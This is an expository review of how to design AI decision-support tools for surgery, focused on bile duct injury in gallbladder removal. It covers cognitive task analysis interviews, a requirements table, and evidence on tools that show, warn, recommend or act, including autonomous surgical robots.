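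Lapses are the most straightforward target for software. It could detect that one criterion of the critical view is missing, or that the surgeon is moving into a dangerous step. *Computer vision in surgery* lists cutting in the wrong place, unsafe dissection and misplaced clips among the errors that software might help prevent. In Way and colleagues' videos of the most common injury, the clips did not reach all the way across the duct, which also suggested that the duct was too wide to be the cystic duct. The misread X-rays are another good target. Whether dye has filled the upper ducts is a fairly clear question, and software could check it every time, whatever the surgeon believed.

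Misidentified anatomy matters more, but it is harder to catch. Software, like a second surgeon, could provide a fresh opinion. *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors* (Khalid, Laplante and colleagues, 2023) describes GoNoGoNet, a program that marks safe and dangerous zones for dissection. Its developers trained it on videos in which expert surgeons had marked these zones. If the image itself creates the illusion, those experts may have misread the anatomy too, and the program could repeat their mistake with high confidence.

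The misleading arrangement may also be missing from the training data. If it leads to injury in one operation in 1,000, a collection of 300 ordinary videos has a 74% chance of containing no such injury (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Developers could seek out videos of injuries, or give the software information that the surgeon's normal view lacks. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of research up to August 2026, covers systems that combine video with a fluorescent dye that can make the bile ducts glow.

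No single surgeon sees enough late complications, such as a narrowed duct, to learn what patterns precede them. A hospital could use software to look for these patterns by linking thousands of operation videos to patients' later records. Kahneman and Klein warn, however, that an algorithm needs a reliable, measurable outcome. Hospitals can't measure whether a conversion to open surgery was unnecessary, because no record shows what would have happened if the surgeon had carried on. Software trained on past conversions could therefore learn to predict when surgeons convert, but couldn't learn which conversions were necessary.

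## Finding the decisions and information a tool should serve

A design team that knows which errors software could catch in principle still has to find out which decisions surgeons struggle with in a particular operation, what information they use and what they lack. Asking surgeons directly is not enough, because they make many decisions without noticing and may be so used to working around missing information that they no longer think of it as missing. Cognitive task analysis includes several methods for uncovering these decisions and gaps, and the critical decision method is one of the most widely used.

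### A critical decision interview, pass by pass

In a critical decision interview, the expert goes through one difficult case four times. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe each pass in *Cognitive Task Analysis* and advise interviewers to learn the field's terms and routines beforehand, so that experts can speak freely.

In the first pass, the team asks for a particular kind of case, and the surgeon chooses one in which their own decisions affected the outcome. Researchers studying intensive care, for example, asked consultants for a difficult referral that specialists had disagreed about. A team designing a gallbladder tool might ask for an operation in which the surgeon was unsure which duct they were looking at. The surgeon tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only if the surgeon goes off topic. The interviewer then asks what happened just before and just after, since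 a misjudgement may have begun with a scan the surgeon read the previous day.

In the second pass, the interviewer retells the story and the surgeon corrects it. Together they make a timeline and mark its turning points. One interviewer helped emergency commanders do this by asking which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to a closely related interview from the US health agency AHRQ, recommends recording what the person thought and perceived as well as what happened. An entry might read: "Uncovers a tube. Assumes it is the cystic duct. Surprised by its width."

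The third pass takes the longest, because the interviewer questions the surgeon about each turning point. Brown and colleagues list sample questions, which a team could adapt for a surgeon who was deciding whether to clip that tube:

- What were you looking at, and which detail mattered most?
- What were you trying to achieve at that moment?
- What else did you consider doing, and why didn't you do it?
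- How sure were you that this was the cystic duct?
- What information would you have liked to have?

In the last pass, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if the facts had been different. For *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015) asked specialists how they would have responded if the patient had caught a different pathogen. An interviewer might ask a surgeon what they would have done if the tube had been narrower. The interviewer also asks what a novice would have done differently, which can reveal cues the expert uses without thinking. If the surgeon says a trainee might not have worried about a clip that didn't reach across the tube, the team has found a cue that software could look for.

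Experts can only guess what novices would miss, so it helps to interview less experienced people too. For *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition to Inform the Design of a Congenital Heart Disease* (2022), Assadi, Laussen and colleagues interviewed six specialists in children's heart defects and seven emergency doctors who sometimes treat the same children. The specialists quickly recognised how a child's heart worked and turned to what might go wrong next. The emergency doctors considered a wider range of illnesses, and one described struggling to find out the child's anatomy from the records. The researchers might not have learned of this problem if they had interviewed only the specialists. They used the differences between the two groups to design a prototype decision-support application.

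### Costs and quicker versions

Militello (2026) writes in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that an interviewer may spend up to two hours on one incident and needs practice to do it well. In the 1990s, Militello led the development of quicker methods for the US Navy. In one of them, the expert works through a simulated case instead of recalling a real one, so the interviewer does not have to find a suitable incident or reconstruct its timeline. After a six-hour workshop, graduate students new to these methods could get relevant, accurate information from firefighters and Navy technicians.

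Analysing a whole operation takes much longer. In *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues (2026) allow three to six months for interviews, typically with more than 15 experts. Their framework is for assessing surgeons' skill, and a team studying one or two decisions could probably manage with less.

The best evidence that cognitive task analysis is worth the effort comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which training based on it had an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. A tool based on the same kind of interview might not help as much, because a trainee can practise what the experts know, while a tool has to detect the relevant cues during an operation.

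### What other methods find and miss

| Method | Finds | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision interview | Cues, goals and doubts behind a difficult decision | Up to two hours per incident, plus analysis | What the expert forgot or never noticed; ordinary cases |
| Observation | What people do and say, and when | Hours in the operating room for each case | Thoughts with no outward sign; rare events |
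| Thinking aloud over video | How different surgeons interpret the same picture | Editing the video and analysing long transcripts | Touch, responsibility for the patient and the effects of the surgeon's own actions |
| Questionnaire | How common a known problem is | A few minutes per person | Problems that the questions do not cover |

Hindsight affects interviews most. A surgeon who knows that a duct was injured may remember being more suspicious than they were, or give a better reason for cutting than they had at the time. Brown and colleagues accept this but say the method aims to show how experts think, not to establish exactly what occurred. This defence is weaker when the purpose is to design a tool, because the tool needs cues that were really there. Militello cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview, but a consistent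 account can still be wrong. If there is a video of the operation, the team can check whether a cue the surgeon reported was visible.

Experts also leave out much of what they know. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014), three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the front of the neck. On average, they omitted 73% of the decision steps on a reference list. In later interviews they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, so even a skilled interviewer missed a third. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers based the list partly on interviews with three other surgeons, and it would lack anything that none of them could put into words.

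Video can prompt surgeons to mention things they would not think of in an interview, as it did for the experts who thought aloud in St-Martin's study. *Surgeons expertise during critical event* used the same method with eight experienced and eight novice surgeons, who watched a gallbladder removal that involved bleeding. The experienced surgeons had a fuller picture of what might happen next and were more aware of possible dangers. A team that asked only what surgeons could see might have missed this difference.

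Observation is better suited to problems of teamwork. In *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (De Luca, Longa and Passerini, 2026), three annotators rated each clip of simulated robotic knee replacements and named the event that had most harmed teamwork. This method lets annotators judge whether people are sharing information, but not what the surgeon is privately unsure about.

Interviewers who ask for challenging cases will mostly hear about dramatic ones. A tool based on these cases may be of little use in ordinary operations, including easy ones where surgeons' attention is liable to drift. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, avoided this problem by giving experts scenarios based on earlier observations of normal work, such as inserting a breathing tube amid interruptions.

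Questionnaires can cover many ordinary cases with little effort. *Episodes of strain experienced in the operating room* collected 693 short recollections from staff after 113 operations, with response rates above 93%. A team could use a similar questionnaire to find out how often a problem raised in its interviews occurs.

Common problems do not necessarily cause harm. *Expert intraoperative judgment and decision making* analysed gallbladder removal with ten expert surgeons and identified 75 potential errors, 65% of which it traced to decision-making and 32% to situation awareness. Way and colleagues blamed misperception for nearly all the bile duct injuries they analysed. The two studies define their categories differently, and the first counted potential errors while the second counted actual injuries. A single frequent mistake can cause more injuries than dozens of rare ones, so a team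 should use interviews to find candidate decisions and injury data to rank them.

### Keyhole kidney surgery: 25 challenges

The kidney study mentioned earlier, *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?* (Joeres, Schindele and colleagues, 2019), derived a list of information needs from the steps of an operation, then compared existing software with that list. In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon must remove all of a tumour, keep as much healthy kidney as possible, and protect the blood vessels and the collecting system, which gathers urine inside the kidney. Many surgeons clamp the artery to limit bleeding, and then have to work quickly because the kidney has no blood supply.

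Joeres and colleagues first used published descriptions to divide the operation into 46 steps. Nine experienced urologists in Germany marked the steps they found most difficult or risky, and each discussed two or three of them in detail in a 60- to 90-minute interview. The interviewer asked about cues and strategies, then read out decisions a surgeon might face at that step, taken from a list of 340 that the team had prepared. The urologists said which decisions mattered and what information helped them decide.

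The interviews produced 25 challenges:

| Type of challenge | Number |
|---|---|
| Finding the way, or locating a structure | 13 |
| Detecting damage or a complication | 5 |
| Making a strategic decision | 3 |
| Checking that a critical step has worked | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

The strategic decisions appear to be whether to clamp at the start, whether to clamp later if not, and whether the tumour can be shelled out without a wider margin. Surgeons therefore described far more difficulties in finding things than in choosing a strategy. The method may exaggerate the difference, because it was based on the steps of the operation and was not designed to cover complications, which are likely to force a change of plan. The figures count distinct challenges, so they do not show how often each arises or how much harm it does.

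To work out what information would help, the researchers looked at what the surgeons had asked for, which structures they had named as relevant, and what they had to remember or judge by gut feeling. For example, a surgeon who is unsure whether every relevant artery is clamped needs to know whether blood is still reaching that part of the kidney and whether the clamps are fully closed. The researchers did not identify any information from the interviews that would help a surgeon react to unexpected anatomy. The reconciliation cycle matters most in this situation, and it may be hard to predict what information the surgeon will need.

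The researchers then found 34 publications on software for this operation. Twelve dealt with managing the blood vessels, 20 with removing the tumour and two with both. None dealt with repairing the kidney afterwards, although surgeons had described seven challenges in that phase, such as finding leaks in the collecting system. Only four of the systems displayed the collecting system.

The gap probably has a technical cause. Many of the systems relied on scans taken before the operation, which software has to align with the live picture. The kidney changes shape when the surgeon moves it, clamps its artery and cuts into it, so the scan may no longer match by the repair phase. Taking a new scan at that point would take time while the kidney is clamped or bleeding. Developers seem to have built tools for the phases where they had usable images, but the surgeons needed help in all three.

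Joeres and colleagues ended their search in June 2019, so later software may have filled these gaps. A team starting now could use their list of needs as a draft, but would have to repeat the search. Further interviews would probably add to the list, because only five of the nine surgeons discussed the repair phase and some of the challenges came from a single surgeon.

### What doctors wanted from a risk tool

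*Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) starts from the cyclic model of surgical decisions, in which surgeons keep reassessing the situation and adjusting the plan. However, its tool, MySurgeryRisk, is mainly for use before an operation. It uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of nine complications after surgery, including kidney injury, sepsis and death within 30 days.

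Twenty surgeons and anaesthetists at the University of Florida took part in 11 sessions. Before seeing a prototype, they discussed an invented patient and how they currently judge risk. This order is useful because people who have seen a prototype tend to talk about its buttons and colours instead of their own work.

The doctors wanted to see how the risk would change if, for example, the patient stopped smoking. They wanted the tool inside the hospital's record system, with no typing, and they wanted to know which data each estimate was based on. The new feature they suggested most often was a comparison of predicted and actual complications in their own patients, which would give them some of the feedback that surgeons often lack.

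The surgeons did not want the tool to advise them whether to operate. "That feels icky to me," one said. One group also pointed out that the developers had trained the tool only on patients who had surgery, so it could not show what would have happened to those patients without surgery.

Doctors also said that some of the most important information was missing from the records or unreliable. They wanted to know how frail a patient was, or whether the patient could walk around the block, and often had to ask the patient or the family.

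Doctors may not ask for what would help them most. Participants mainly used an existing risk calculator for patients they already thought were at high risk. In an earlier study that Davidson and colleagues cite, doctors estimated lower risks than MySurgeryRisk, which was more accurate for every complication except cardiovascular ones. A tool might therefore be most useful for patients the doctor isn't worried about, but doctors are unlikely to ask for help with those patients.

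The cyclic model had little visible effect on the requirements. Participants made many of their decisions in clinic, weeks before the operation, and most of the features they wanted were for planning or talking to patients. The project is a good example of consulting users, but it does not test whether the model leads to a better tool for use during surgery.

### A requirements table for a difficult gallbladder

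A team can organise what it learns in a table, with one row for each decision. The example below begins with a scenario from CMPA, which provides legal protection to Canadian doctors. A surgeon who is running late is removing a 75-year-old man's gallbladder. The surgeon's preferred angled camera is unavailable, so he uses a straight one. He finds bowel stuck to the gallbladder, and during a difficult dissection he notices fluid that looks like bile.

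The later decisions are invented, and the entries are illustrations based on the research described so far. A real team would fill them in from its own interviews.

| Decision | Cues used | Unsure of | Information that would settle it | Time | Could a camera-based system supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep peeling the bowel off the gallbladder? | How easily the tissue separates | Where the bowel wall begins | The position of the bowel wall | Minutes | Partly: visible edges only |
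| Carry on after seeing bile? | Colour and position of the fluid | Whether it comes from the gallbladder or a duct | The source of the leak | Minutes | Partly: only if the source is in view |
| Clip and cut this tube? | Its width, position and movement | Whether it is the cystic duct | A complete critical view, or an X-ray of the ducts | Minutes | Partly: the view, but not hidden ducts |
| Press on the bleeding or clip it? | Where the blood wells up, and how fast | What lies beneath the blood | The bleeding point and its distance from the main duct | Seconds | Partly: from footage just before the bleed |
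| Pause because the patient is unstable? | The anaesthetist's warning; the sound of the monitor | How long the patient can tolerate surgery | Blood pressure, heart rate and the anaesthetist's opinion | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Call a colleague? | Slow progress; the surgeon's own unease | Whether the case is beyond their ability | The surgeon's experience, and who is available | Minutes | No |
| Drain the gallbladder and come back later? | Dense scarring; the patient's age | Whether he could cope with a second operation | His general health and his wishes | Minutes | No |

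The team should drop the last three rows if its tool will use only the camera. These include the row about calling a colleague. Software could measure how long the dissection has stalled, but the same delay could mean that one surgeon is out of their depth and another is being careful. More training video would not solve this, because the video doesn't show that difference between the surgeons.

A decision still matters after its row is dropped from the tool. The team could connect the software to the anaesthetic monitor, or the surgeon and anaesthetist could agree beforehand on the blood pressure at which the anaesthetist will speak up. Agreeing takes almost no effort, and the anaesthetist can add an opinion that the monitor cannot provide.

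The rows marked "partly" need narrower questions. Software cannot reliably answer "Which duct is this?" from an image when scar tissue hides the other duct. It is more likely to answer "Does this view meet the three criteria?" correctly, because the criteria describe what a surgeon should be able to see. Similarly, software might find the moment when bile first appeared, but if the fluid came from behind the gallbladder, the surgeon would still need an X-ray to find the source.

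Bleeding should probably rank low, even though some of the information is on video, because surgeons' intuition should already be good here and they have only seconds to take in anything new. The distance to the main duct is the most valuable information in that row, because damage to the duct may not show for months.

The team also has to check each remaining row against the equipment surgeons will have. This surgeon's straight camera shows the hepatocystic triangle from fewer angles than an angled camera would, and software using the same video has the same limit. A system tested only on video from angled cameras might not be able to judge the critical view in this operation.

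## Choosing the tool's role: showing, warning, recommending or acting

After a team chooses which decision its tool should support, it has to choose how much of that decision the tool will take over. When a surgeon is about to clip a tube, software could outline the structures in view, warn that the critical view of safety is incomplete, advise an X-ray, or place the clip itself. Much of the software could be the same in each case, but the surgeon's job would be very different.

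### Four roles and the decision models

| Role | Example in a gallbladder operation | What the surgeon still does | Part of the models it would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Outlines the gallbladder, or answers a question about the view | Interprets, chooses and acts | Recognition, or reconciliation if the surgeon asks |
| Warning | Signals that one criterion of the critical view is missing | Works out what is wrong and what to do | Slowing down |
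| Recommending | Advises partial removal | Accepts or rejects the advice | Comparing options |
| Acting | Clips and cuts the duct | Supervises, and takes over if necessary | None, because the surgeon no longer decides |

The links in the last column are inferences. Researchers built the decision models by studying surgeons who had no such tools, and no published study seems to have tested whether a tool in one of these roles helps in the way the models suggest.

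Showing anatomy should help surgeons recognize it, because recognition starts from cues and an outline can make a faint edge easier to see. But a label such as "cystic duct" also supplies the interpretation, and a wrong label will strengthen the illusion that leads surgeons to cut the main duct. A display can also be close to a warning. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot system that highlights the surface of the gallbladder, where surgeons should dissect, and an "alert zone" near the main duct.

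Giving information on request suits the reconciliation cycle, in which the surgeon already has a question. In the invented case of the wide tube, the surgeon might have asked for the width of the main duct on the old ultrasound. *SurgStreamer* (2026) describes software that monitors live surgical video on request. But surgeons ask only when they are unsure, and most of those who cut the wrong duct did not doubt that they had the right one.

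A warning doesn't require the surgeon to have doubts, so it could reach one who is drifting. But the software has to interrupt at the right time, and the experts in St-Martin's video study often disagreed about when that was. The warning should also give a reason, such as the lower gallbladder still being attached to the liver, because closer attention alone may not correct a misleading view.

Recommendations fit best where surgeons compare options, as they reported doing for about half of their key decisions. A surgeon who has recognised a familiar situation is not comparing options, so advice may seem irrelevant. Some recommendations could come before the surgeon is under pressure. *Computer vision in surgery* suggests that software could assess at the start how difficult a gallbladder looks and advise whether a trainee or an experienced surgeon should operate.

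### How current tools work

GoNoGoNet is a showing tool that colours safe areas for dissection green and dangerous ones red. Its developers took ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals, according to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Three expert surgeons marked the zones on each frame, and a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery reviewed their work. The safe zone lay in the hepatocystic triangle near the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the dangerous zone lay deeper, towards the main duct and the vessels entering the liver. The developers trained the software to classify every pixel because rectangular boxes would fit the irregular zones badly.

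Alseidi, in *Evaluating the Future Role of Surgical AI in the Operating Room*, explains that the developers tested GoNoGoNet by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training it on most of the data and testing it on the rest. One of their main measures was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision is the share of the coloured area that the experts also marked, and sensitivity is the share of the experts' area that the software coloured. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports F1 scores, which combine the two, of 0.70 for safe zones and 0.83 for dangerous ones in cross-validation. In a later test on new data, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.80. The software still classified 92% of pixels correctly, but that figure mostly reflects background outside both zones. It coloured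 only 52% of the area the experts considered safe.

If those averages combine in the usual way, precision for the safe zone was about 0.66, so roughly a third of the green area lay outside the zone the experts had marked. Another model, listed in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, had almost the same F1 score for safe zones (0.57) but made different errors, finding 82% of the safe area with a precision of only 48%. The F1 score weights both kinds of error equally, but surgeons would probably prefer GoNoGoNet's, because a missing patch of green is less dangerous than green over a duct.

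The hepatocystic anatomy review also describes a newer system, developed with data from two institutions, that scored 0.966 for safe regions and 0.923 for hazardous ones. These scores are far higher, but they come from different videos and differently defined regions, so they do not measure how much the technology has improved.

Researchers have also run the zone-marking software on videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons' instruments touched tissue outside the green zone more often in the operations with an injury. However, the contacts that caused the injuries occurred in red, green and unmarked areas, so staying in the green zone would not have prevented all of them.

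DeepCVS, from Mascagni's group, instead assesses the critical view of safety. It outlines the anatomy, then judges each of the three criteria, and can present the results as text. Surgeons can check a statement such as "two structures: not met" against the picture more easily than they can check a coloured patch. The systematic review lists a later system of this kind with 95% accuracy, judged against two expert surgeons.

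Surg-R1 is a vision–language model that answers questions about surgical images in words. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (*Surg-R1*, 2026) trained it to reason at three levels. It identifies the instruments and tissues, works out what each instrument is doing, and then infers the stage of the operation or the state of the critical view. For example, it might identify a grasper and the gallbladder, note that the grasper is pulling the gallbladder away from the liver, and conclude that the surgeon is dissecting.

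Jiang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and first trained it on 2.8 million labelled surgical images. They then gave it about 41,000 explanations written by GPT-5.1, which had seen the correct answers. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average:

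advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives eight answers. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right ones. In the last stage, the researchers added the model's own explanations when these ended in the correct answer. For questions the model kept getting wrong, they used a commercial model.

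The reward used to train Surg-R1 depends on the final answer and the format, not on whether the reasoning is true. The model can therefore give a convincing explanation that is not the real basis of a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues write that surgeons must validate the explanations before anyone uses them in operations, and that generating them is still too slow for real-time use. *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment* (2026) also aims to make the software's judgement open to inspection.

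| Task | Surg-R1 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of a gallbladder removal | 80.9% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Stage of a gastric bypass | 49.9% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Instrument, action and target, all correct | 51.7% | 6.8% | 8.2% |

Surg-R1 was 92.5% accurate at assessing the critical view on images from one Chinese hospital and 87.4% on images from another, which Jiang and colleagues describe as approaching expert level. How good these results are depends on how often the view was complete in those images. In the Sichuan study of ordinary practice, surgeons obtained it in 24 of 160 operations. On a similar mix of images, a program that always answered "incomplete" would be 85% accurate without ever identifying a complete view.

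The most serious error is confirming an incomplete view. Suppose software judges 1,000 views, of which 150 are complete, and is right about 90% of each kind. It will confirm 135 complete views and 85 incomplete ones, so 39% of its confirmations will be wrong. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) addresses this problem and aims to control the risk of confirming the view when even experts disagree about it. A team without such control could limit its tool to reporting what is missing, so that it never indicates that it is safe to cut.

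### General models and specialised ones

Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* is more sceptical about large models. It describes a study in which researchers and surgeons tested AI on 66 videos of neurosurgery. YOLOv12-m, a small specialised program with 26 million parameters, outperformed every vision–language model in the study, even though those models had billions. People without surgical training had nearly perfect scores, far better than the AI.

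The title is much broader than the test, which was to find instruments in the picture. Surgeons already know which instrument they are holding. If a model fails at such an easy task, there is reason to doubt that it could interpret a scarred hepatocystic triangle, but success would not show that it could.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, Poudel and Simon (2026) found that Qwen2.5 was the best of the large models they tested. After extra training, it did about as well as Grounding DINO, an object-detection program. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested whether models used the image at all by rewording questions to give away less of the answer. Without extra training, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 28.1% to 24.6%. EndoChat, although made for surgery, was less accurate on both versions of the questions, falling from 18.2% to 16.4%.

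Surg-R1 comes from the same Qwen2.5 family, which suggests that the right training matters more than a model's size. That agrees with the Chicago Booth researchers' case for specialised data, but not with the broader claim that large models cannot read surgical video. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so a design team should test current models on the decision its tool will support, using images from its own hospitals. It could also combine general and specialised models, as the Booth researchers suggest, by having a general model pass narrow tasks, such as finding an instrument, to small specialised ones.

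### Information or advice: an experiment in trauma care

A tool's accuracy on stored images does not show which role helps people decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two roles directly in the emergency treatment of severely injured children. The study included 35 clinicians from six US health organisations: 20 from surgery (mostly trainees), 10 from emergency medicine and 5 from intensive care.

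Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases based on real patients. The researchers chose cases in which a statistical model had rated the need for a blood transfusion or brain surgery as borderline. A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and examination findings over about 90 seconds. The clinician had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. For transfusion, two physicians had independently reviewed the records and agreed on the correct answer. For brain surgery, the researchers counted whatever had actually happened as correct, although a child may have surgery without needing it.

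The clinicians had no support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed recommendations and risk estimates once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations, two per case, of which nine were correct and three wrong. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

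After excluding one clinician who had technical problems, the researchers analysed 816 decisions. An odds ratio above 1 means that the first condition produced correct decisions more often:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

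Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without support and 64–68% of the time with information and recommendations, but the experiment did not show that adding recommendations was better than giving information alone. Neither kind of support significantly changed how long clinicians took.

The timing of the answers suggests that the recommendations themselves had a fairly small effect. Clinicians often decided before they had heard all the findings, as experts who rely on recognition would. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, they had moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. When they saw correct advice, they changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times but kept a wrong answer 51 times. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer only twice.

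Some of the apparent benefit also arose before any advice appeared. Among the final answers clinicians gave while the voice was still speaking, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with information alone, although the displays were identical at that point. This is partly because the early count leaves out clinicians who answered wrongly at first and later corrected themselves. Including those 16 wrong answers lowers the 64% to about 61%. The rest of the gap must come from chance or from differences between the cases, so the true effect of advice is probably smaller than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

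Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the advice, and 12 had ignored it. One surgeon found disagreement with the system "discomfiting", but an emergency physician found even wrong advice useful "because it forces me to stop and think". The link between recommending and comparing options is therefore too simple, because advice can also prompt a comparison that the clinician would not otherwise have made.

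Trauma care resembles an operation in its time pressure, incomplete information and serious consequences. But these clinicians each worked alone at a computer, listening to a report. They held no instruments, and their actions could not reveal new information or cause bleeding. They answered yes-or-no questions about treatment, which are most similar to choices in a gallbladder operation such as whether to convert to open surgery or settle for partial removal. The experiment provides little evidence about whether advice would help a surgeon who has misidentified a duct.

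Surgical tools will also face a problem of timing. Early advice can shape a decision but rests on less information. Waiting may make the advice more accurate, but the person may have already decided by the time it arrives. In gallbladder removal, a natural compromise is to give advice just before clipping, when the surgeon has exposed most of the relevant anatomy but has not yet done anything irreversible.

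### What surgeons say they want

Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents. The surgeons watched footage of robotic operations on the upper digestive tract and rated the usefulness of five functions:

| Function | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting risks | 4.45 |
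| Answering questions with a vision–language model | 3.94 |
| Guiding decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the step of the operation | 3.36 |

Surgeons therefore preferred showing and warning to recommending. One explanation is that they value information they lack. They usually know which step they are on, which would explain why step recognition came last. The kidney surgeons Joeres and colleagues interviewed also described many more difficulties in finding structures than in choosing a strategy. Surgeons may want to keep control of the decision, but this explains less, because step recognition takes no decision away from them and still came last.

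Surgeons' preferences are a good guide to whether they will switch a tool on, but a weaker one to whether it will help. In this survey, 79% had never used such a tool during an operation and 83% rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or lower, so they were mostly judging an idea. Surgeons who misidentify a duct also feel no need for help at the time, so a tool that challenges a confident surgeon might prevent more harm than one that surgeons enjoy using.

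The trauma clinicians, by contrast, preferred information with recommendations to no support, but did not significantly prefer information alone to no support. The difference may reflect the decisions involved, because a clinician choosing whether to transfuse already has the facts and wants help weighing them. The surgeons in the survey also varied more in their ratings of decision guidance than of anatomy recognition, so some wanted guidance even though its average rating was 3.51. A team should use preferences to choose which roles to test, then measure how each role affects decisions.

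### Support or replacement

Surgeons already use robots in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), but they control the robots' movements. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that controls its own movements during part of a gallbladder operation. It completed the task without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data.

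The robot in *SRT-H* (2025) has two layers of software. The upper layer takes in camera images and outputs an instruction in ordinary language, which the lower layer turns into movement. When something goes wrong, the upper layer outputs a correction instead of the next task, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The project page shows the clip applier approaching both tubes at once before a correction directs it to one.

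To teach such corrections, the researchers put the robot into bad positions and demonstrated how to recover. They recorded about 18,000 demonstrations in all. Recovery matters because the chance of a failure grows with each task. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the dataset, divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks. A robot that succeeded at each task 99% of the time but could not recover from failures would finish all 17 only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷).

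Kim and colleagues call this "step-level autonomy", a more accurate description than headlines about a robot performing a whole operation. The robot clipped and cut on organs outside the body, so there was no breathing, real bleeding or patient who could become unstable. It had to distinguish the duct from the artery, but it did not encounter the inflamed adhesions that make the main duct look like the cystic duct. Electronics360 reports that it was also slower than a surgeon.

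Eight successes are good evidence that the method works, but not that it is reliable. A robot that failed 30% of the time would succeed eight times in a row in about 6% of such tests (0.7⁸). To show with 95% confidence that a robot injured the bile duct no more often than surgeons do (about 0.28% of operations), researchers would need about 1,070 operations without an injury.

Later work has mostly kept a person involved. ACS's *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers in San Diego used humanoid robots to perform surgery on live pigs, including a gallbladder removal. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, so the work tested a new kind of machine, not autonomous decisions. *SurgVIL* (2026) identifies data collection as a central bottleneck for autonomy and notes that skills learned in simulation transfer poorly to real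 robots. It tries to use existing surgical videos instead.

A robot can also do the assistant's work rather than the surgeon's. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) taught a robot to manage the loose thread while a surgeon stitches, and included a live trial with a surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* had one surgeon work with a robot and with human assistants of three levels of experience, on physical models of gallbladder removal and other operations. An assistant's task can affect the surgeon's decisions. For example, a robot that holds the gallbladder determines the direction of pull, which can make the two ducts easier or harder to tell apart.

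The best general argument for replacement is that simple rules often match or beat experts, as they did in nearly all the studies that Kahneman and Klein cite. Similarly, in the trauma experiment, a clinician who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, but those who combined the recommendations with their own judgement were right 64–68% of the time. However, the researchers set the system's accuracy at 75%, so the experiment shows that clinicians can do worse by overriding a more accurate system, but it isn't evidence that such a system exists for surgery.

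Access to surgery is another argument. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) puts the unmet need at about 143 million operations a year. For many of these patients, the alternative to a robot would be no operation, so even a robot somewhat worse than a good surgeon could save lives. But a hospital without enough surgeons may also lack the equipment and staff that a surgical robot needs. A data scientist quoted by Chicago Booth asks whether such hospitals need AI first, or better cameras and more clinicians.

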